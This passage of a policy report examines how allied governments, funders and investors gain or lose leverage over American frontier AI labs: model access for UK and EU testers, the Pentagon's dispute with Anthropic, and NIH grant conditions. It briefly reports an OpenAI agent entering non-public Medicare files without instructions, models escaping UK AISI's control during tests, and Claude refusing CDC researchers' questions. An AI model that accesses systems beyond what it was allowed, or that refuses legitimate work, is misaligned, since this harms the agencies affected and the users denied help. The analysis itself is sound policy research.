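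*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) repeats two reasons a senior American official gave Politico for reviewing models first. The official said the administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said the labs were "American companies" and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

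The security argument has some merit. A model that can break into networks is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each additional organisation that holds it creates another opportunity for theft or misuse. UK AISI itself had lost control of models during tests that summer. But the request would protect American systems only if UK AISI's tests posed a real danger to them, and the official offered no evidence that they did. Waiting for the American tests to finish may also leave little time for British ones if a lab has already chosen a launch date, and UK AISI had struggled to finish its tests of Astra even without such a delay.

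### What the labs did

Anthropic appears to have complied. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1. He added that it could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He gave the example of GPT-6 Astra, which the institute had tested before its release.

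OpenAI's actions are less clear. It launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, the same day Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, took Politico's report to mean that UK AISI would not get these models, but neither company confirmed this. There is no public proof that OpenAI withheld anything.

Astra also casts some doubt on the American official's claim that the policy was consistent. If the policy applied to every new frontier model, either American agencies had finished reviewing Astra before UK AISI received it, or OpenAI had an exemption. The first explanation is possible, because OpenAI submitted Astra for American review before the launch. The official may also have described the policy as settled while the administration was still working it out.

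Anthropic's behaviour fits the bargaining model. The Commerce Department had taken two of its products off the market in June and could do so again. Anthropic valued UK AISI's expert advice on safeguards but could get at least some of it from CAISI or private testers. Complying with the British request would have risked a large penalty from the US government to keep a modest benefit. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it weighed the decision this way, and it may have agreed that American agencies should test the model first.

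### Why the request was reversed

The Telegraph reported on 11 October, 17 days after the Politico story, that the administration had changed its mind and developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed the change in London the next day. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, adds that the restored access covered Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. He writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, but Politico's sources described a request, and no legal order is publicly known.

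Almost all the public explanations come from the British side. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan pointed to a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. Trump's representatives and the two labs did not immediately comment when Reuters asked them.

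British ministers had an interest in presenting the reversal as their own success, but there are other plausible explanations. Washington had asked for a delay until its own tests were over, and its agencies may have finished them. The administration was also becoming more willing to impose safety requirements. Two days before the Telegraph story, the administration's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American officials may also have concluded that they were losing useful tests by a body with a much larger budget than CAISI's.

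Britain does not appear to have made a public concession on regulation in exchange for the reversal. In the speech that confirmed it, Narayan called on the labs to strengthen their safeguards, and the government continued to promote common international standards, which Trump opposed. If Britain had no threat to make and gave nothing up, persuasion is a better explanation than bargaining power. Persuasion is also more plausible because Washington gave up little. American agencies could still test the models themselves, and the administration could make the same request again.

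When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he replied that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

There is some evidence that access did resume. On 1 December, UK AISI published its results for GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the test as a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours without human help. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of the model, which was released about two weeks before the results were published.

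Less is known about access to Anthropic's models. Nobody has said publicly whether UK AISI eventually received Mythos 5.1. This is difficult to check because the British government does not usually give a "running commentary" on which models the institute tests, as Narayan told parliament in January (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The December tests also show what a partner state gains from access. Officials gave Burnham the results before he spoke about AI on 30 November, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals-intelligence agency, told organisations to review their defences urgently. OpenAI released the model with stricter safeguards on high-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for users who wanted fuller access. The institute's results may have contributed to those safeguards, but OpenAI's own rules already required strong protections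 for such a model.

### Australia learns of a breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it one of the first known cases of an AI agent breaking into a public agency's systems without instructions to do so.

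Australia had been building its own expertise on AI safety. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute had announced an agreement with Australia's AI Safety Institute to share research findings and work on better ways to evaluate models. The research agreement could help Australian officials understand such an incident, but it did not oblige an American company to tell them about one.

A right to be notified within a few days when a lab's model enters a government system could not have prevented the breach, but it could have let Australian officials close the hole sooner, check which files the agent had opened and look for other intruders who had used the same route. How much sooner depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach, which is not public. If the company knew in June, Australia lost more than two months, but if it found the breach only while reviewing old logs in early September, a deadline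 that started on discovery would have changed almost nothing. To be useful, a notification right would therefore also need to require labs to monitor what their agents do and keep records that let them spot a breach quickly.

Earlier notice might also have affected a release, though less directly. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, a week before the Australian government heard about the breach. If ministers had known in August, they could have publicly asked whether the new model still had the fault that let one agent into Medicare. OpenAI could still have launched Astra, but it would have been awkward to ignore the question from a government whose systems its agent had entered.

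The American task force's reporting rule may not solve this problem, because if companies report only to Washington, a foreign victim will depend on American officials to pass on the news. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents, but by November it was not yet working, according to VOA. An ally could reasonably ask for a similar mechanism that requires the labs themselves to notify it.

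### Access without a say over release

The cases differ in what each government wanted and in how long it waited.

| Partner state | What it wanted | Pressure it applied in public | What it got | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Mythos for its companies | None reported | A place in Glasswing | About two months |
| Japan | Mythos for its banks | None reported; talks with the US Treasury secretary | Access for three banks, reportedly | By May, soon after the April launch |
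| EU | Mythos for its officials | A complaint about discrimination | Mythos 5 for ENISA to test | About four months after a refusal |
| Britain | The return of testing before release | Lobbying | Permission for labs to share new models | 17 days after the request became public |
| Australia | No prior request reported | None reported | News of a breach in its own systems | About three months after the breach |

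Partner states that succeeded were able to use a model or examine it, but none gained the right to delay a launch or approve the safeguards. UK AISI regained the right to test, the second rung on the ladder of rights, while Australia had trouble reaching the first.

Partner states can get access to a model more easily than a say over its release, because the lab gives up little by granting access and may even benefit. For example, a bank that uses Mythos to repair its software may become a paying customer. The home government can also allow access more easily, because it can let an ally examine a model without giving up control over the company that made it.

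A government that tests a model may still influence its safeguards, as the repairs of 2025 showed. The foreign companies in Glasswing had less chance to do so, because Anthropic gave them the model so they could fix their own software and did not ask them to judge whether it was safe to release.

### Data centres in return for access

Several proposals would give partner states more bargaining power. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, sets out four strategies for countries with substantial economies that cannot match the United States or China in AI. These "middle powers" can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with each other, or hedge by buying from several suppliers.

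Under the first two strategies, a country trades something it has for guaranteed access to models. Data centres are an obvious offer because labs need sites and electricity. Chatham House advises countries to use their energy, location and market to get preferential treatment when they commit themselves. It cites the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in the American data-centre initiative Stargate. The Emirates gave up some technological independence in return for infrastructure investment and access to advanced models.

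The June order applied to foreigners everywhere, so a lab that had promised continuous service to the host of its data centre would have had to break either the promise or American law. A lab's guarantee therefore offers little protection unless its home government gives one too. Chatham House recommends formal agreements between governments that specify access and the conditions for suspending it. Washington would probably insist on an exception for national security, the ground it gave for the June order.

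The pattern of access in June doesn't suggest that data centres were decisive either. The Financial Times named Belgium and New Zealand among the countries joining Glasswing, but not the Emirates. Its list came from unnamed sources and may be incomplete. Still, the list fits Anthropic's stated interest in critical software better than the idea that countries traded data centre sites for access to models.

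As in Vernon's obsolescing bargain, a host country gains some power once the buildings are up. It could threaten to raise electricity prices or restrict the site if it lost access to the models. But this would damage its reputation with other investors, and the American government might respond in an area where the host is weaker.

### Supply-chain chokepoints

Some partner states supply products that American AI companies cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI processors, and Japan supplies specialised chip-making materials. In theory, such a country could withhold these products unless American labs gave it access to their models or a say in their release decisions.

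No government is publicly known to have used a chokepoint to seek access to American models in 2026. South Korean chip-makers and organisations in the Netherlands joined Anthropic's Glasswing, but the two countries gained no visible advantage over Spain or Sweden. Samsung and SK Hynix also met Anthropic's criteria, since an attack on a major chip-maker could do damage around the world. A chokepoint might still have helped them without anyone mentioning it, which the public record could not show.

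*Middle power AI agency* (2026), an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues against using these positions as "instruments of pressure". It predicts that if middle powers organise themselves, the United States will retaliate, for example through licence conditions on advanced processors, stricter terms in cloud contracts or pressure through security alliances. American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment built abroad with American technology, so the supplier's own government doesn't fully control it. Brookings would rather have both sides recognise their mutual dependence as a reason for restraint.

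Restraint is sensible advice for avoiding a trade war, but it did not protect partner states in June or September. Washington cut off their access even though their suppliers were just as important to American industry then. This mutual dependence may have been too distant from the dispute to affect the decision, since an official worried about a cyber model is unlikely to think about Dutch lithography unless somebody raises it.

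### Bargaining together

Partner states could also negotiate as a group. Chatham House expects collective bargaining to make it harder for a superpower to isolate one country. Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to commit part of their public purchasing to shared AI projects and to open their tenders to each other's suppliers. EU public authorities alone buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, compared with the €10 billion in public funding available for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres). Brookings mainly wants to use public purchasing to build alternatives, but a buyers' group could also ask American labs for testing or prompt notice of incidents.

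The cases of 2026 offer little encouragement for pooled bargaining. The EU is the largest standing example, and its officials waited longer for Mythos than Japan's banks did. The comparison is imperfect, because a lab has more to fear from giving its model to a regulator than to a bank, but it shows why members of any coalition would be tempted to negotiate separately. While Anthropic was refusing the EU, Japan could get what it wanted through bilateral talks and had no reason to wait for the Europeans.

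Other countries had reason to join Britain in responding to the dispute over UK AISI, because the American official had spoken of reviewing models before sharing them with "partners" in general. The published accounts credit only British lobbying. Countries acting together might have won more lasting terms than Britain did alone, or they might have made the administration less willing to back down.

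Brookings acknowledges that international trade rules limit how far governments can favour chosen suppliers, and that European states compete over who hosts computing centres and whose companies benefit. It contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European plan for shared cloud infrastructure. Airbus became a successful aircraft maker because it had capital, a company responsible for delivery and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X had a standards association and little money, and never produced a competitor to the American providers. A negotiating group for AI would need discipline similar to that of Airbus, including a rule against separate deals.

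### Alignment and Pax Silica

Another strategy is to align with the United States and expect better treatment in return. States do this mainly through Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and models. Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the EU, which joined in late June after initial French opposition.

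Membership did not bring reliable access. The export-control order applied to citizens of all five founding partners six months after they had signed. Alignment with the United States may have helped some of them in smaller ways, since Japan's banks reportedly got Mythos early. But India and the EU also got access, and the EU had not yet signed when its agency reportedly joined Glasswing.

Washington may also want its partners to stay out of competing initiatives. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation. Brookings points out that the letter never named China, so the same wording could apply to a group of allies trying to bargain together. The draft was undated, and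 Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, all participants in Pax Silica. The signatories agreed to work together against economic coercion, the theft or smuggling of sensitive technology, and threats to the ports, power supplies and networks that AI depends on. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

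The declaration calls for partners to help protect American technology, but VOA's account of it mentions no promise of access to models and no role for partners in release decisions. Washington had twice restricted foreign access to frontier models over the previous year, so a commitment on access would have been valuable to the signatories. They may have asked for one and failed to get it, or they may have considered supply chains more urgent.

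Chatham House regards aligning with a superpower as a bet that the superpower will remain willing and able to provide access. It recommends keeping enough domestic expertise to leave if the terms get worse. Britain has that expertise in UK AISI, but the institute needs access to a model to test it.

### Several suppliers, or models of their own

Hedging worked better for the EU than alignment had for others. When Anthropic refused the EU access, OpenAI offered it a model, and ENISA had Astra before it confirmed that it had Mythos 5. Rivalry between labs can therefore give a partner state a good alternative. That alternative disappears if Washington asks all the American labs to hold back at once, as it tried to do in September, so a state that wants to hedge against the American government needs a supplier outside American jurisdiction.

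In October, Narayan said Britain had to develop more technology itself to have a greater say over AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Chatham House regrets that Britain let Google buy DeepMind in 2014 and wants governments to have the power to block such sales. If it had not been sold, DeepMind might have given Britain a frontier lab under its own authority, though it might not have been able to pay for its later research without Google's money.

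Current projects are some way from replacing American models. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, a venture that builds models for robots and industry. It aims to produce a broad model around the 2028 fiscal year. Its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia, so Washington could restrict the supply of chips even though the project is meant to reduce dependence on the United States. Mistral also relies on Nvidia hardware, and on Microsoft for some of its financing and customers. By its science ministry's count, South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 in the United States.

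Brookings also warns that a government that spends heavily on another general-purpose model may find few buyers, because Chinese companies give away the weights of models that are nearly as good as the best. It recommends that governments concentrate on areas such as hospitals, railways and power grids, where customers care who controls the system. It also suggests keeping open-weight models as a fallback for when access to closed ones stops.

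Having its own model would make a partner state's threat to cancel a contract with an American lab more believable, but only while the state is still a valuable customer. It would not give the state any right over an American release. A country that moved entirely to its own models would be safer from being cut off, but it would have no business left to withdraw, and an American AI agent could still break into its health portal.

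## Conditions attached to contracts, grants and investment

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, threatened to stop doing business with Anthropic unless it dropped two limits on how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused and lost the business. Research funders have attached conditions to their funding for longer, mostly in biology. Foreign state funds now own shares in several labs.

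### The Pentagon's demand on Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed history of what followed.

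Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the department asked the model and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

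In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put such a clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

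Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies, and designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could be used to sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Lin noted that using the Act would treat the company as essential to national security, while the supply-chain designation would treat it as a danger.

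Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Even so, the department gave itself six months to stop using Claude and kept negotiating. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, sent Amodei draft contract language, commenting that they were "very close here", but the two sides never reached a deal.

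### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on the designation under the law about sabotage by an "adversary". She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism of the government, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with models already running on military systems.

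The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law it applied covers risks from "any person", and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority read it as requiring no hostile intent. For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic's training of the model could constrain military operations. The majority also found that the designation resulted from the company's refusal of a contract term, not from its advocacy. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

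The two courts also interpreted the same incidents differently. The appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority gave weight to Anthropic's theoretical ability to influence the model through training and updates. Any developer of a military model has that ability, so this part of the reasoning could apply to every lab that sells to the Pentagon.

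Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

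For now, the surviving designation lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider bans. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the law may be usable against any domestic company whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. Before 2026, a company that refused a contract term could expect to lose the contract. If the ruling stands, such a company may also lose its business with the Pentagon's other suppliers.

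### Who should limit military use

The government argues that in a democracy, elected officials should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Voters can replace a president and Congress can tighten surveillance law, but neither chooses Anthropic's chief executive. The government's practical argument is that a commander could not plan around having to ask a supplier for permission. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to telephone for permission, in real time, if it needed an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

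Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. It had tested Claude and did not think it was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for systems that can do so much with information about Americans. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers if it disagreed.

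The reliability argument is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A better model would remove the objection to weapons, but it would make mass surveillance more effective. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which is a fault in the product. But its main objection was to a use that Congress had not prohibited, and the democratic argument against that objection is strong.

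The democratic argument, however, only supports the department buying from another supplier. It does not justify forbidding a catering company with a military contract from using Claude for its accounts. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but struck down the measures that went further.

### What rival labs accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on 27 February, hours after the ban on Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract allows use for all lawful purposes but rules out using the models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. OpenAI kept the models on cloud servers and runs the safeguards itself. After public criticism, it added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. A few days before the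 announcement, Axios had reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic claimed to protect similar things by different means. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would hold even if the law changed, though the company could not have detected a breach. OpenAI accepted limits tied largely to existing rules, some of which the department can rewrite, and kept technical controls that might catch a forbidden use. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater", a claim that nobody outside the classified systems can check.

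Neither the department nor Anthropic needed this contract enough to concede, because the department had several suppliers ready to sign and Anthropic had plenty of other customers.

### What the threatened revenue was worth

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports from the company's stock-market filing that revenue then grew to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. All of Anthropic's government contracts together brought in less than 1 per cent of annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

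The ban on dealing with contractors was a much bigger threat. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A hypothetical loss of $3 billion would have equalled about two-thirds of what the company earned in 2025. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

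Under the bargaining model, the contract alone should not have been enough to make Anthropic give in, and it wasn't. The threat of a ban might have been enough, but Anthropic refused even after the government had made that threat. It may have doubted that the government would impose a ban while the military relied on Claude, or expected a court to intervene, as Lin did within a month. It may also have thought that giving in would do it more harm than refusing. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose, and some of its staff had presumably joined because of that purpose. The refusal also won it customers. CNBC reported that Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend.

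The government's purchasing power failed to sway this company in February, when it could lose the Pentagon as a customer and still sell to almost everyone else. In June the company obeyed the export-control order, which rested on legal authority over the product and left it no lawful way to refuse.

### Biology's first safety rules

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began attaching safety conditions to genetic engineering in 1976. Biologists had just learned to join DNA from different species (recombinant DNA), and some feared they might create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg had asked colleagues to put off certain experiments. NIH's guidelines banned the riskiest work and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one.

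The threat of losing funding gave the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research their force. In their present form, the guidelines apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money for it, including research funded by others. NIH may suspend or end the funding of an institution that breaks them. One professor's carelessness could therefore end colleagues' grants, so the university had a reason to supervise everyone. Each university also had to set up a biosafety committee, which gave NIH local oversight without sending its own inspectors.

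Following the rules could take a lot of effort. In 1978 a Harvard team racing to clone the human insulin gene needed a laboratory at the highest containment level, so its members flew to a British military site at Porton Down to use one. The experiment failed because of contamination. The team probably would not have made the trip if it had thought it could ignore the rule.

Companies without NIH grants had no funding to lose by ignoring the agency's recombinant DNA guidelines. *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, noted that the guidelines did not legally bind these companies. They still largely followed the guidelines, and several asked NIH to approve large-volume production, which the guidelines restricted.

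Companies had several reasons to comply with the NIH guidelines. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 to bind industry by law, and an accident at a company that had ignored the guidelines would have helped those bills pass. That same year, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH rules compulsory for every laboratory in the city. A firm that caused harm after ignoring a published safety standard would also have been easy to sue. Many of the founders were university scientists who still depended on NIH. Compliance also became easier from 1978 onwards, as NIH relaxed the rules after experience suggested the original fears were exaggerated.

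Nobody systematically inspected private laboratories, so the evidence that they behaved well is mostly that they sought approvals and that few breaches came to light. Even so, a funder's rules became the standard for a whole industry, though only under the threat of legislation. That makes this the most encouraging precedent for AI, where the labs are private and few need public grants.

NIH could also punish conduct abroad, outside the reach of American hospital rules, if the researcher still needed its money. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. NIH withdrew part of his funding and put his later applications under extra scrutiny.

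### The funding pause of 2014

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread between mammals through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding, including from private sources, to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government began reviewing such experiments case by case before funding them.

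Officials could easily enforce this condition because they only had to withhold a payment, but deciding which experiments it covered was much harder. When the pause ended, The New York Times reported that NIH had at first halted 21 projects and later exempted ten. Some exemptions were probably sensible, since work on vaccines and on animal models of disease can involve altering a virus. But the exemptions left scientists and officials arguing over what an experiment could "reasonably" be expected to produce, and the officials often had to rely on the applicant's description.

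The pause also did not apply to work funded by another government or a private donor. A similar freeze on public money for AI research would barely affect a frontier lab, which pays for its own training runs.

### A grant condition that had to reach Wuhan

One disputed case under the pause was an NIH grant for research on bat coronaviruses. NIH had awarded it in 2014 to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The payment was a subaward, so the institute answered to EcoHealth, and only EcoHealth answered to NIH.

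In 2016 NIH allowed the planned experiments on the condition that EcoHealth stop the experiment and tell NIH immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original strain. The health department's inspector general examined this arrangement in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards and Subawards*, a January 2023 audit of grant management that makes no finding about the origin of COVID-19.

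According to the audit, NIH gave EcoHealth only limited guidance on how to meet the condition. EcoHealth's progress report for the fifth year was due in September 2019 but arrived in August 2021. NIH concluded from the report that virus growth in one experiment had reached the limit. EcoHealth disputed this, said it had reported the relevant data earlier, and blamed the delay partly on being locked out of NIH's online system. Whether or not EcoHealth was locked out, NIH failed to follow up on the missing report for nearly two years, even though it had marked the grant as needing special care.

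In November 2021 NIH asked EcoHealth for the Wuhan institute's original laboratory notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth passed the request to the institute and received no records. NIH ended the institute's part of the grant in August 2022, and in 2023 the health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years. In January 2025 the department barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years.

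These penalties came too late to get the notebooks. NIH had suspended the grant in 2020, so the Wuhan institute had no payments left to lose by the time NIH asked for the notebooks. The inspector general also found that NIH had made procedural mistakes when it first terminated the grant in April 2020, which weakened its position. NIH, as an American agency, also could not send inspectors into a Chinese government laboratory. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded in a separate 2023 report that NIH could do more to manage the risks of foreign subawards.

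NIH now requires foreign subrecipients to provide copies of notebooks and data at least once a year while they are still being funded. In 2025 it also announced that it would replace subawards to foreign institutions with awards it can track directly.

A partner state that funds AI work abroad could require logs and test results on a fixed schedule and make each payment depend on the previous delivery. A right to request them only after an incident would be much weaker.

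### Grants for alignment research

UK AISI also gives grants. Its largest programme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with £15 million. It pays for research on keeping AI systems under human control, in awards of £50,000 to £1 million. The institute has run smaller programmes on safeguards and the wider social risks of AI.

The recipients are mainly academics and non-profit organisations. Grant terms can require them to spend the money as agreed and report on their progress, but cannot bind a lab that isn't party to the grant. The research might still change a release through its findings rather than the grant's conditions, for example if a researcher discovers a way to detect hidden misbehaviour and labs adopt it.

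The labs also provide some of the money. Anthropic was among the project's first backers, and OpenAI pledged about £5.6 million in February 2026. Britain could in theory copy NIH and require any lab that takes public research money to follow safety rules in all its work. NIH could do that because universities couldn't get comparable sums elsewhere, but a lab would decline a £1 million grant with such a condition.

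### Foreign state funds as shareholders

State investment funds offer sums large enough to matter to labs. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in xAI and Anthropic, and Singapore's GIC helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026.

A shareholder can influence a company through votes, a board seat, access to information or the promise of more money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects most of the board. A state fund that buys ordinary shares gets one vote per share, within the remaining 49.9 per cent. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says this structure insulates Anthropic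 from investor pressure. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors of its company. No state fund is publicly known to have a seat on either lab's board.

Much less is known about information rights. Large investors in private companies usually receive financial reports, and a fund could also ask for briefings on unreleased models. The labs have not published their agreements with these funds, so outsiders cannot rule out such briefings. American law discourages them, however. Even if the lab agrees to the terms, the US government can review and block an investment that would give a foreign investor a board seat, non-public technical information or a say in decisions about critical technology. A passive stake avoids much of that scrutiny.

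When the bankrupt exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national-security grounds. An Abu Dhabi fund bought a large part of the stake, which carried no voting rights. In July 2025 Wired published a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the Gulf after all. He wanted purely financial investment and still opposed building large training centres there. OpenAI went further, accepting Emirati investment and also planning a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

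Amodei conceded in the memo that the hope of future investment could give these states "soft power" over the company, even without formal rights. He proposed taking what money Anthropic could get without conditions and refusing any conditions that came later. The memo is unusually frank evidence that a lab's leader considers future payments a source of leverage.

Anthropic is now better placed to refuse investors' conditions. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and it sold shares to the public in November. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it may need to raise much more. If revenue fell short and private investors hesitated, a fund able to invest tens of billions could ask for more than a financial return. There is no public sign that such a fund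 has asked a lab to change a release.

### What made a condition bind

| Condition | Money still to come | How the payer could check | Other sources of money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines at universities | New grants every year | Safety committees on site | Few | Broad compliance |
| Pause on virus experiments | New grants | It controlled the payments | Some private and foreign funders | Funded work stopped unless NIH made an exception |
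| Reporting rule for the Wuhan research | None by the time NIH asked for records | Only through EcoHealth | Not known | A late report and no notebooks |
| Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause | Up to $200 million | By reading the contract | Thousands of other customers | Refused |
| State funds' stakes in labs | Possible future rounds | Not known | Many other investors | No known condition on releases |

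A lack of other sources of money seems to have mattered most. Universities accepted costly rules from NIH because hardly anyone else could pay for their laboratories, while Anthropic rejected a clause it could easily have satisfied on paper. The prospect of future funding mattered nearly as much. Cline submitted to sanctions for work he had done overseas because he wanted further grants. The Wuhan institute had no such reason to comply once NIH had cut off its funding.

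Recipients' promises were meaningful only if someone could inspect their work. Committees at American universities could see experiments on site, whereas NIH learned about an experiment in Wuhan from a report that came two years late. Conditions on a lab's internal use of a model would be closer to the Wuhan case, unless the lab agreed to have government staff or independent evaluators on its premises.

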